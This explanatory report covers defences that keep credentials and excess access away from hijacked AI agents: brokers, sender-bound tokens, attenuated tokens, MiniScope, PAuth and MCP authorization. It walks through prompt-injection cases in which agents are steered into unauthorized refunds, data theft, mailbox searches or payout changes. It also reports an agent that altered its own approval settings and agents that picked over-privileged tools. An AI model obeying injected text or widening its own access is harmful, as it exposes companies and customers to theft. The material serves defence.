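1. The model names a connector, "payments", and asks for a $90 refund on a particular order. Its request contains no key.
2. The broker, which runs as a separate process, looks up the connector's record. The record gives the payment service's address and the place in the request where the key belongs.
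3. The broker checks that the request is going to that address, and refuses it if not.
4. It adds the key and sends the request.
5. It removes any credential from the reply and returns the rest to the orchestrator.

The last step is needed because some services repeat parts of a request in their replies, which could put the key into the model's context after all.

A broker can check more than the destination. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes an academic prototype that gives the agent a temporary handle for one kind of request. Before adding the secret, the broker checks that the handle is still valid, that the request doesn't repeat an earlier one, and that the agent hasn't used up its quota. It also rejects any request that includes the agent's own authorization header. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could insert the attacker's key and upload the company's files to the attacker's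 account at a permitted service.

If the orchestrator can run code, the key must be kept out of that code's environment variables, files and outgoing requests, as well as out of the prompt. The broker must also send each key only to the service it belongs to. Otherwise, a hijacked model could request a connection to the attacker's server, and the broker would attach the key. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes that trusted software read the destination from the live connection so that the model can't misstate it, as a browser does when someone logs in with a passkey.

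A program on a cloud machine can often request a token for the machine's service account from an internal address called the metadata service. If the model's code can reach that address, it can obtain a working credential that the broker never handled.

### Brokers in use

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a broker in a commercial product. In an earlier design, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container (an isolated environment for running programs) as the credentials, so an attacker could steal them just by injecting an instruction that got Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic considered giving Claude narrower tokens, but this would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with them. Instead, it moved the OAuth tokens for connectors to a vault outside the container. A proxy now fetches the right token and calls the outside service, and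 neither Claude nor the program running it receives the token.

*Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in healthcare, describes a smaller arrangement, with a separate broker beside each agent. An audit before the change found keys scattered across start-up scripts, workspace files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. According to the paper, an attacker who takes over an agent can now reach the broker's interface but not the keys behind it. The attacker can still send requests through the interface, within its limits on destination, rate and size.

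Many developers don't yet work this way. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent security, finds that many frameworks still direct developers to put keys in unencrypted environment variables.

Speed is unlikely to be the reason. In tests on local servers, Jin and colleagues' broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request and 0.21 milliseconds to a remote command. When prompts asked the agent to reveal its API key, the two systems without a broker leaked it every time, while Jin and colleagues recorded no leaks with theirs. None of the three systems made an unauthorized request, including the two without a broker, so the test couldn't show whether the broker would have stopped that kind of misuse.

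### Testing a broker from inside

Kenney and colleagues tested their employer's product, Corvic Security Vault, on September 27, 2026. They ran code in the sandbox where an agent's own code would run and looked for ways to reach the credentials. They did one experiment with a connector to GitHub and another with a connector to FRED, an economic data service from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They set the expected result of each probe beforehand and scored 16 probes in seven areas.

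All 16 probes produced the expected result. GitHub returned the account's details even though the sandboxed code had supplied no key. The researchers found no credentials in the 20 environment variables, and none of the 12 common credential files they looked for existed. They also contacted three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, and found no key in the replies. OpenAI's API rejected a request as unauthenticated while the GitHub connector was attached. Requests to two cloud metadata services timed out.

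The successful GitHub request gives the other results their value, since a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing.

The FRED connector failed because its record specified that the vault put the key in a request header, but FRED requires it in the web address and rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately from the 16 security probes because no key leaked. It shows that storing a key safely doesn't ensure that the connector will work, and it leaves GitHub as the only service where the experiments confirmed a working login.

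The tests also left out some likely routes for theft. One is a redirect, in which a permitted service sends the broker to another address. If the broker repeats its request there with the key still attached, the key reaches the wrong server. The researchers also didn't test a permitted service that an attacker had taken over, the vault's encryption, or its separation of one customer's secrets from another's.

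They also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault. Each score is the threat's likelihood multiplied by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leaks through logs and error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |
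| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Theft by sending a key to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Discovery of a key in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |

These are the judgments of people who work for the vendor, not measurements, but the order is believable. The vault helps most with exposed keys and least with excessive permissions, because a key that can issue any refund can still do so from inside a vault. The drop from 25 to 12 for indirect injection has weaker support because the experiments didn't include an injection attack. Kenney and colleagues say that an established injection benchmark would be the most valuable next test.

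### Tokens that work only with a key

A broker hides a token without changing it. As Ganesan points out, the secrets in a vault are still bearer tokens, so if a service carelessly logged one, a copy taken from the log would still work.

A sender-constrained token works only with a cryptographic key held by the program it was issued to. *RFC 9449* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) defines one way to constrain tokens like this, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The program generates a private key and a matching public key, and keeps the private key to itself. When it requests a token, it signs the request with the private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key.

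From then on, the program sends a new signed proof with every request. The proof covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token, which is a short fingerprint computed from it. The service checks the signature and confirms that the token belongs to the same key. Suppose a thief copies the token from a log and tries it on a service that supports DPoP:

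| What the thief sends | What the service does |
|---|---|
| The token alone, as if it were a bearer token | Rejects it |
| The token and a proof signed with the thief's own key | Rejects it with the error "Invalid DPoP key binding" |
| The token and a copied proof | Rejects it if the proof is too old or names a different address, or if the service recognises the identifier as already used |

A service that doesn't support DPoP would probably accept a copied token as an ordinary bearer token, so both the service and the authorization server have to support DPoP.

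Mutual TLS achieves much the same result. The program proves its identity with a certificate when it opens an encrypted connection, and the token works only over connections that use that certificate. IETF's *RFC 8705* says this prevents unauthorized parties from using or replaying stolen access tokens. DPoP is meant for programs that can't practically use these certificates, such as those that run in a browser.

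In both methods, the private key has to be harder to steal than the token. If the two are in the same folder, one command can copy both. Ganesan would keep the private key in a security chip that signs requests but never releases the key. Nobody has fully built this design, and it has a weakness on ordinary computers, where the operating system often can't prove which program asked the chip for a signature.

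Most connectors also aren't ready to use such tokens. Ganesan notes that MCP's authorization rules produce bearer tokens by default. Ganesan also cites the security company Astrix, which analyzed 5,205 open-source MCP servers and found that 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, which are similar long-lived keys tied to a user's account. Only 8.5% used OAuth, which DPoP requires.

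### What the key doesn't prevent

A hijacked orchestrator still has its key or can get requests signed. If the model follows an injected instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the program signs the request like any other, and the mail service accepts it.

Fett and colleagues recognise this problem in web browsers, where a malicious script in a page can use the page's key without copying it. They see no likely defence at that level except preventing the script from running, and they leave the threat outside DPoP's scope.

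They also describe how an attacker can prolong such an attack. Code that can use the key may sign proofs dated in the future and send them out with the token, for use after the attacker has lost access. A service can block this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable number that the service supplied. The orchestrator is exposed to this attack only if the attacker can run code that reaches the key, because influencing tool calls alone does not let an attacker get proofs signed in advance.

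### How long does a stolen credential work?

A stolen credential stops working when it expires or when someone revokes it, whichever comes first. If *E* is the time from the theft to expiry and *R* is the time from the theft to revocation, then

exposure window = min(*E*, *R*).

The result depends heavily on how quickly the company notices. Akeyless, which sells software for managing secrets, reported in 2026 that organizations take 14 hours on average to detect a compromised AI agent and nearly a week to contain the incident. This is a vendor's figure, but it can serve as an illustration. Suppose a company revokes the stolen credential as soon as it detects the theft, and the thief can download ten customer records a second.

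| Stolen credential | Time left before expiry | Exposure window | Records taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key with no expiry date | Unlimited | 14 hours | 504,000 |
| Refresh token | 90 days | Up to 15 hours | 540,000 |
| One-hour access token, stolen 20 minutes after issue | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 24,000 |
| One-minute access token | At most 1 minute | At most 1 minute | 600 |

A stolen refresh token can give a thief access for up to an hour after the company revokes it, because the thief can exchange it for a one-hour access token just before the revocation. Some services verify an access token's signature without checking with the issuing server that the token is still valid, so they may accept it until it expires.

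Short credential lifetimes limit how much a thief can copy, but they don't prevent a single expensive action, such as issuing a $50,000 refund within a minute.

The one-minute token comes from Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, which proposes a broker that issues a new token for each step of a task. In Hartman's example, an agent reads performance data from Amazon's cloud, queries a database, files a ticket and notifies the staff on call. Hartman says an attacker who compromises the agent during the first step couldn't move on to the database, because the agent would have only a token for reading performance data at that point.

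This is true of a thief who has copied the token, but someone steering the agent could have it request the next one. The broker would have to detect that the request is suspicious, which is hard when the agent normally queries the database.

### Refresh tokens, revocation and rotation

Short-lived access tokens give little protection if the thief also gets a usable refresh token. DPoP can bind refresh tokens to a key too. According to Fett and colleagues, an authorization server can do this even when the services behind it still accept only bearer tokens. Programs that log in to the authorization server with their own credentials already have similar protection, because the server accepts a refresh token only from the program that received it.

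Some authorization servers also replace the refresh token every time a program uses it. If a thief and the real program both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a token that the server has already replaced. The server can't identify the thief, but it can cancel the access and make the user log in again.

A broker makes it easier to revoke an agent's access, because a company can disable the agent's connector without changing the underlying key. Other programs that use the key keep working. If someone may have copied the key, the company still has to revoke it at the service that issued it.

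Rotation means replacing a credential, either on a schedule or after a suspected leak. With a broker, the company updates one record instead of searching for copies in scripts and configuration files. But issuing a new key doesn't necessarily cancel the old one, and the cancellation is what went wrong at Cline.

Many leaked keys apparently stay valid because nobody revokes them. According to figures cited by Ganesan, 2,117 of the secrets that GitGuardian found in public MCP configuration files, or about 9%, were valid.

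Hartman suggests planting fake credentials where an attacker would look for real ones. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so any attempt is a strong sign of compromise, and the broker can immediately revoke the agent's other credentials, which shortens *R* in the formula above. This works only against an attacker who looks for credentials, since one who gives the agent ordinary-looking tasks would never use the fake ones.

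### Forgotten agents

Revocation also depends on somebody remembering that the credential exists. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* covered a 12-week study by Arrakis Security of thousands of AI agents in its customers' systems. About 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run in 60 days, and 44% hadn't run in 180 days. The idle agents still had their credentials and connections.

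Some of those agents may run only once a quarter, so 60 days without activity doesn't prove they are abandoned. The 180-day figure is stronger evidence of abandonment. Arrakis's chief executive said that in most companies nobody is responsible for an agent, so nobody removes its access when people stop using it.

Nineteen percent of the agents had non-expiring API keys and tokens in their configurations. About a quarter of the dormant agents could be started from outside the company through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts the agent without verifying who sent the request. Someone who found the address could therefore make a dormant agent use its old credentials without stealing them.

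These agents belonged to one security vendor's customers, so the percentages may not apply to companies in general. A fairly simple remedy is to give every agent a named owner and every connector an end date. A broker alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a forgotten agent could keep making requests through it.

### Does a broker put every secret in one place?

A single break-in to a broker could expose every key it holds. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their broker is a high-value target, and their guarantees don't cover an attacker with full control of the computer it runs on.

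Hartman, who favours brokers, illustrates the danger with the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many AI providers and often holds a key for each. Hartman says the attack succeeded because LiteLLM kept long-lived credentials in one place with broad access, but the explanation in LiteLLM's own reports is different.

On March 24, 2026, someone published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the problem to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The packages searched any computer that installed them for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent what they found to a server that didn't belong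 to LiteLLM.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's automated build system. The system didn't require a specific version of Trivy, and it ran one that attackers had compromised. That version could read the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM because the scanner shared an environment with the rest of the build.

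LiteLLM presents this as its current understanding, not a final finding. Schaumann's (2026) advisory from the day after the attack, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, also names the Trivy compromise as the apparent cause. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, and it didn't involve prompt injection.

The concentration of customers' keys in LiteLLM therefore wasn't how the attackers got in, but it increased each victim's possible loss. A company that installed an altered version on a computer holding all its AI keys could have lost every one of them. The official Docker image of LiteLLM's gateway, a ready-to-run package of the program, wasn't affected because it specified exact versions of its components. Hartman also estimates that 500,000 corporate identities were affected, a figure that doesn't appear in either of LiteLLM's reports.

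An orchestrator without a broker already keeps its secrets in one place. Moving them to a broker puts them in a smaller program that doesn't take instructions from emails or web pages. The broker still needs protection against ordinary break-ins, and one that serves a whole company is a more valuable target than any one assistant.

Hartman proposes splitting the broker into two parts. One decides whether to approve a request but holds no credentials, and the other issues credentials but acts only on signed approvals. This helps, but an attacker who controls the first part could approve harmful requests, and one who controls the second might be able to take the credentials directly.

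A company can also reduce how many credentials any one broker holds. If each assistant has its own broker, as in *Caging the Agents*, a break-in at one broker exposes only that assistant's keys. Where a service supports it, the broker can obtain short-lived tokens when it needs them instead of storing a permanent key. After the attack, LiteLLM began separating the security scanner from the publishing step in its release process and replacing its permanent publishing credentials with temporary ones.

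## How can each task be given only the access it needs?

A broker keeps the payments key away from a hijacked assistant, but the assistant can still request any operation that the key permits. A company can narrow this access by choosing whose authority the assistant uses and passing on only part of that authority for each task.

### Whose authority does the assistant use?

If an assistant uses a shared service account, or its maker's account as some Copilot Studio agents do, everyone who uses the assistant gets the same access. If it instead acts with the permissions of the person asking, each service can apply the rules it already has for that person.

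This stops insiders from getting around those rules, but it doesn't stop a stranger from hijacking the assistant by email. An employee's access rights are also much broader than most tasks require.

If the assistant simply used the employee's own token, services couldn't tell the two apart. A 2020 standard called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) lets the authorization server issue a separate token for the assistant:

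1. After the employee logs in, the program around the model holds a token that represents the employee.
2. The program sends this token to the authorization server with a second one that identifies the assistant. It asks for access to one service, such as the customer database, and lists the operations it wants.
3. The server checks whether this assistant may act for this employee. If so, it issues a new token that names the employee as the subject and the assistant as the actor.
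4. The database applies the employee's rights and can record both names.

If the assistant delegates to a sub-agent, another exchange can produce a token that lists the sub-agent as the current actor and the assistant as an earlier one. Dantuluri and Sundi describe this as a record of the delegation chain. If forty people share one agent, this record would help an investigator because each database entry could include the name of the person who made the request. But it wouldn't identify a stranger whose email hijacked the agent, because the stranger is never part of the chain.

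The standard also lets the authorization server decide whether the new token is narrower than the old one. An exchange can therefore record who is acting for whom and still grant more access than the task needs.

### Narrowing a token at each step

Attenuation means deriving from a credential a weaker one, which its holder can narrow further but never widen. Macaroons, a kind of token that researchers introduced in 2014, do this with a chain of signatures. A macaroon carries a list of conditions called caveats, and a service accepts it only if every caveat holds. The issuer computes the first signature from a secret key *k* and the token's identifier. Each added caveat *c* then produces a new signature:

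s₀ = H(*k*, identifier)

s₁ = H(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = H(s₁, c₂)

H is a keyed hash, a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The token contains only the latest signature. Someone with s₁ can add a caveat and compute s₂, but someone with only s₂ can't recover s₁, so they can't remove the caveat. The service knows *k*, so it can recompute the whole chain and check the signature.

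Suppose an employee asks for a summary of one email thread, and the orchestrator gives the reading to a sub-agent.

| Time | Holder | Caveats on the token | What the token permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Broker | None | Everything in the mailbox |
| 10:00 | Orchestrator | Read only, thread 4471, until 10:10 | Reading one thread for ten minutes |
| 10:02 | Sub-agent | The same, plus no attachments | Reading the text of that thread for eight more minutes |

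A message in the thread contains a hidden instruction to search the mailbox for password resets. The sub-agent obeys, but the service refuses the request because it fails the thread caveat on the sub-agent's token. The orchestrator can't hand over a broader token because it never had one.

This protection depends on the full token staying with the broker. If the orchestrator also held it, a hijacked orchestrator could use it instead of the narrow one. The mail service must also be able to check the caveats. Most mail services accept ordinary OAuth tokens instead, so the broker would have to check them itself and then make the request with its own broader access. A copied macaroon works for anyone until 10:10, unless one of its caveats ties it to a particular program.

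Biscuit tokens support the same kind of narrowing but use public-key signatures, so a service can check a token with a public key that can't create new ones. Checking a macaroon requires the secret key, which can also create new macaroons.

### Assuming the agent is already hijacked

In *Delegation Without Trust* (August 2026), Dantuluri and Sundi propose testing agent systems as if an attacker wrote everything the model produces. A system passes only if the agent still can't exceed its delegated authority or use a stolen credential elsewhere, and every action leaves a record of who delegated it.

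The paper applies this standard to four widely used frameworks. The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysed MCP's July 2026 authorization rules. By default, the first three did not limit a hijacked agent's tool calls. None of the three is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add their own checks. MCP did somewhat better, because each token works for only one server and the server checks it outside the model. But MCP's rules don't require an agent to narrow access when it delegates to another agent.

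Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker of about 160 lines of code. At each delegation, it issues a short-lived token that covers only the sub-task and works only for the agent that receives it. The broker also checks every tool call. They tested it on 2,000 random delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 actions, and assumed that the sub-agent was compromised each time. The sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions when it inherited the main agent's token, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker.

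The size of that reduction depends on the set-up. The average task happened to need 1.5 actions, and an environment with twice as many actions would have made the improvement look twice as large. The researchers put more weight on the finding that the sub-agent's access depended on its task and did not grow as the company added tools.

The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, and each decision took about 2.6 microseconds. However, the tests didn't use a live model, and the researchers haven't connected the broker to any of the four frameworks. They haven't released its code, so nobody else can repeat the tests. The paper also devotes a section to LLM Shield, which the researchers' employer sells.

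The paper's claim that the broker blocks confused deputy attacks by outsiders holds only for requests that exceed the delegated authority. Suppose the orchestrator delegates "issue refunds" to a payments sub-agent, and an injected instruction asks for a refund on someone else's order. The broker would allow that request because it is within the sub-agent's authority. If the orchestrator had delegated only "refund up to $90 on order 8841", the attacker could get at most a $90 refund that the customer wasn't owed. The amount of misuse that remains possible depends on how closely the grant fits the task.

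### Dividing the connectors between assistants

A company can also reduce access without a new kind of token by giving different connectors to different assistants. For example, it could split the six-connector assistant into one with mail, the web and the customer database, and another with documents, the code repository and payments.

The first assistant has two entry points for a stranger's text, two private sources and two exits, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. The second has one entry point, three private sources and one exit, so it has 1 × 3 × 1 = 3. The total falls from 45 to 11, provided the two assistants exchange no text.

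The split also prevents useful work. Neither assistant can handle a refund, because the customer's message and the payments key are on different sides. An employee can't have an assistant email a contract from the documents folder, turn a customer's complaint into a repository issue, or look up an error message online while fixing code. Other divisions are possible:

| Assistants | Paths | Can one assistant handle a refund? | Can a stranger's text reach the assistant with the payments key? |
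|---|---|---|---|
| All six connectors together | 45 | Yes | Yes |
| Mail, web, customer database / documents, repository, payments | 8 + 3 = 11 | No | Yes, in repository issues |
| Mail, customer database, payments / documents, repository, web | 3 + 8 = 11 | Yes | Yes, in emails |
| Mail, web, customer database / documents, repository / payments | 8 + 2 + 0 = 10 | No | No |

The second and third rows have the same number of paths, but only the third lets an assistant handle refunds. The path count covers only data theft, but both divisions also leave the payments key open to injected instructions. A separate payments assistant removes that risk, but an employee must then enter each refund by hand.

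In every arrangement, the employee can undo the separation by pasting a customer's email into the other assistant. A shared memory, or a folder that one assistant writes to and the other reads, would also undo it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore proposes analysing before deployment how permissions held by different agents may combine.

### Who should choose the scope?

Token exchange and attenuation can enforce a narrow grant, but someone has to decide what it should contain. Services offer limited choices. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) counted 79 operations in Gmail's interface but only 10 scopes, and 120 operations in Dropbox's with 13 scopes. Even a scope that covers one operation may be too broad, because it usually doesn't limit the amount or the recipient. For instance, an ordinary OAuth scope might let an assistant make bank transfers without restricting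 it to sending $100 to Bob.

Asking the user to approve each call gives finer control, but people tire of it. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that users who face a stream of low-level requests turn on automatic approval. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested a fixed set of permissions once, when the user first connected the service. Neither team tested how carefully real users read these requests.

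Letting the model choose its own access is worse. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, even though a less privileged one was enough. An attacker who has hijacked the model can also have it request whatever access the attack needs, as AgentForger did when it changed its own approval settings.

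Some proposals still let the agent decide what access it needs. In Jia and Peng's *OAuth Scope Aggregation* (2026), a draft internet standard, an AI agent works out the smallest set of scopes for a whole workflow and requests them together. This would spare users repeated consent screens. But if the agent had already read a malicious email, it could include any scope the attacker had asked for in that email, and the user would have to notice the extra scope.

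A program can reduce this risk by fixing the limits before the model reads any outside text. CapScope, the system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), does this for coding agents. It sets a ceiling on the agent's access based on a prediction of what the task will need, before the code repository's text or any tool results are available. The orchestrator can later propose access for a sub-agent, but only within that ceiling.

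This works best when the user's request shows what access the task needs. "Fix the spelling in the help page" does, but "deal with this customer's message" could require a refund, a replacement or only an apology. The access limit for that task must allow all three, or the assistant will need to ask for more after reading the message.

### MiniScope

MiniScope takes the choice of scope away from the model. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make, and a separate program calculates the narrowest permissions that cover those calls. If the user hasn't already granted those permissions, MiniScope asks for them. It then checks every call and adds the real credential itself, so it also serves as a credential broker.

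The calculation is less simple than it sounds because several scopes may permit the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. MiniScope assigns each scope *v* a cost based on the number of operations it permits, sets *x*ᵥ to 1 if it selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't, and minimises

Σ cost(*v*) × *x*ᵥ

on the condition that at least one selected scope covers each planned call. Suppose the first call works under scope X, which permits 5 operations, or scope Y, which permits 9. The second call works only under Y. Picking the narrowest scope for each call would select both, at a cost of 14. MiniScope selects only Y, at a cost of 9.

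Zhu and colleagues tested language models on the same problem, using synthetic requests for ten real services. The three commercial models, all from 2025, found the best answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and the two open models did so in 20% to 34%. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the agent's running time.

The best scope depends on how scopes are scored, however. Counting permitted operations ranks a scope that allows one kind of deletion ahead of a scope that allows ten harmless lookups. Developers can use another scoring method, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the solution is unique. Two sets of permissions may each be enough for a task without either containing the other, and someone then has to judge which is safer.

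The researchers also compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with what the connectors' tools needed. Six connectors asked for too much:

| Connector | Operations permitted | Operations under the narrowest sufficient permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
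| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, had tools only for reading mail, but its permissions also allowed changing and deleting it. A hijacked model couldn't use the extra permissions without a tool for them, but a thief with a copied token could. These findings date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed their connectors since.

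MiniScope's protection against a hijack depends on the user. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope asks for permission to send and delete, and the user refuses. But the user expected to be asked about sending, and might have approved both without noticing the deletion.

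In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation in 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the simulated user's habits. A user who always chose "Always allow" soon stopped seeing confirmation prompts, because the agent had accumulated every permission it needed. MiniScope also doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permissions granted. For example, if the assistant may send email, an attacker can have it send one to the wrong person.

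### Authorizing the task itself

Sharma and colleagues address that problem by having the user authorize a specific task. Their system, PAuth, checks each call, including the amount and the recipient, against the user's own words. In their main example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
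2. Each bank uses its own language model to translate the task into a short program. The model sees no emails or web pages, so nothing the agent reads can influence the translation. Ordinary code then extracts a rule for the calls that the bank should expect.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with its signature.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches Citi's signed figure. Chase confirms that $1,200 is over $1,000 and that a quarter of it is $300, then makes the payment.

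If a hijacked agent tried to send $301, or $300 to someone else, Chase would ask the user about that payment. The user can judge this question more easily than a general request to allow transfers because it includes the amount and the recipient.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for instance by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth referred all 634 calls to the user, which the paper counts as blocking them. With the tasks' original wording, 71 ran without interruption and 29 needed the user's approval. After the researchers rewrote some of the tasks to spell out missing details, all 100 ran without interruption.

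One of the rewritten tasks originally asked the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack using details in another person's message. "Deal with this customer's message" is similar, because what should happen depends on a stranger's text. PAuth would have to ask the employee about the refund, or the employee would have to give the order number and amount at the start. Giving the details at the start is safer but leaves the assistant with less of the work.

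PAuth relies on each service's model to translate the task correctly and on the user to review the text before signing it. If the user pastes in a stranger's instructions, those instructions become part of the signed task. Each service also sees the whole task, including parts that concern other companies. Services would have to adopt PAuth, or a company could run a trusted proxy that makes the checks and holds ordinary OAuth tokens. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038, and each service would pay that separately.

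The published results don't show whether PAuth or MiniScope is better, because PAuth's study measured whether calls matched a task and MiniScope's measured whether permissions were minimal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed evaluation criteria and recommends measuring wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. PAuth's 29 interruptions and MiniScope's 18% to 60% are early evidence on that burden, but neither figure comes from real users.

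### MCP's authorization rules

Most connectors still rely on OAuth scopes, and many obtain their tokens under MCP's rules. Zuplo's *OAuth 2.1 authentication for MCP servers*, a guide from a company that sells API management software, describes the process in the July 2026 version. When a client first contacts a server without a token, the server rejects the request and points the client to its authorization server. The client sends the user there to log in and receives a token that names this MCP server as its audience. The server must check the audience so that a token for the mail server doesn't work at the payments server.

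The rules also recommend starting with few scopes and requesting more when a task needs them. But a hijacked assistant can trigger such a request, and the user then has to judge whether the task requires the extra access.

Authorization remains optional in MCP, and many servers don't use it. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live remote servers by Zhou and colleagues, who found that more than 40% offered tools without authentication. They were able to test 119 servers that used OAuth, and all of them had at least one authentication flaw.

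Some of the flaws involve how programs register with a service. OAuth's original design relied on developers registering each program in advance. Parecki (2026) explains in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* that this isn't practical when thousands of programs may connect to thousands of servers. Dynamic Client Registration lets a program register itself on the spot by sending a name, a logo and the address to which the server should return the user after login. The server can't reliably verify who sent these details, so an attacker can register a program under a trusted product's name.

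In December 2026, Salt Labs, the research team of the security company Salt Security, reported weaknesses connected with open registration at three organizations it didn't name: a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service. According to EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers Could Have Enabled Account*, each of the three separate weaknesses could have exposed permissions that users had already granted. The article describes what an attacker could have done, so it isn't evidence that anyone took over an account.

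Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes a design that can lead to account takeovers. Many MCP servers connect to an older service using one shared identity for all their clients. If a user has already approved that identity, the older service may skip its consent screen the next time. An attacker can register a new client with the MCP server and send the user a link, and the earlier approval may then give the attacker's client access to the user's account.

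The MCP server is the confused deputy here, and the attack involves no language model. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* tells developers to prevent it by showing their own consent screen for each client before sending the user to the older service. Even perfectly narrow permissions for the assistant would offer no protection, because the attacker gets a separate token.

The July 2026 version of MCP deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, according to Zuplo's *Dynamic Client Registration not supported in MCP clients*. Its replacement identifies a program by a web address where the developer publishes the program's details, so a server can see which domain is responsible. Parecki notes that this doesn't solve the problem for desktop programs. Deprecation doesn't switch off existing registration pages. Some large services never offered open registration, and Cloudflare's *Static OAuth client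 credentials for MCP server portals* (2026) lists Slack and GitHub among those whose MCP servers still require registration in advance.

### Connectors that change after approval

Even a carefully chosen grant can become outdated when the connector changes. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports changes in 931 (37%) of the 2,517 connectors the company tracked from mid-May to the end of June. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes.

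Most of the changes it counted were new tools and rewritten descriptions, many of which were probably harmless. More serious changes were rarer. Connectors requested 86 new OAuth scopes, and Slack, Brex and Dropbox appear to account for about two-thirds of them. Twenty-one read-only connectors gained tools that could create, change or delete data. That is less than 1% of the total, but a company may have approved one of the 21 specifically because it was read-only.

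Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number of tools that could change data rose from 3 to 10. Another 283 connectors began adding their own instructions to the model's context, which also gives anyone who takes over one of these connectors a way to inject text.

PromptArmor says changes rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent. Under OAuth, an existing token can't gain a new scope without a further grant, but a new tool can use any scope the token already has. The excess permissions Zhu and colleagues found therefore matter even when no tool uses them. If a read-only mail connector already has permission to delete messages, its provider can later add a deletion tool, and the user may never see a consent screen.

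A company can prevent this by saving the list of tools it approved and having its broker reject any others until someone reviews them. It would also need to compare each tool's description and input fields with the approved versions, since a tool can change what it does while keeping the same name. Some connectors change every week, so the reviews could take considerable work, and a company that approves changes automatically would lose the protection.

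## What can check each action before it runs?

A list of approved tools limits which tools an assistant can call, but not what it does with them. An approved refund tool can still send money to the wrong person. To prevent that, something has to check the amount and recipient of each refund before it runs. Security engineers call this a policy enforcement point, which is code outside the model that allows or denies each action according to fixed rules.

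### The right tool and the wrong account

Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes capability gating, which decides which tools a model may call, from per-call authorization, which decides whether it may make a particular call with particular values. Developers often treat these as one decision. Suppose a merchant's assistant has a tool that sets the bank account for the merchant's payouts. The company permits the tool and has verified one account, `acct_MERCHANT_001`, but an injected instruction gets the model to propose `acct_ATTACKER_999` instead.

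The tool's schema can reject a call with a date in the account field, but it accepts the attacker's account number because the format is right. If nothing else checks the value, the model's output in effect determines which accounts are allowed.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three widely used toolkits for a default check that compares such values with a policy and denies the call when there is doubt. All three limit the tools, but none has this check.

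| Toolkit | What limits the tools | What happens to the model's values |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tools the developer supplies | The toolkit usually checks their format, then runs the tool |
| LlamaIndex | The tools the developer supplies | The toolkit passes them to the tool |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A list of permitted actions and the scope of the Stripe key | The toolkit forwards the amount, customer and other details |

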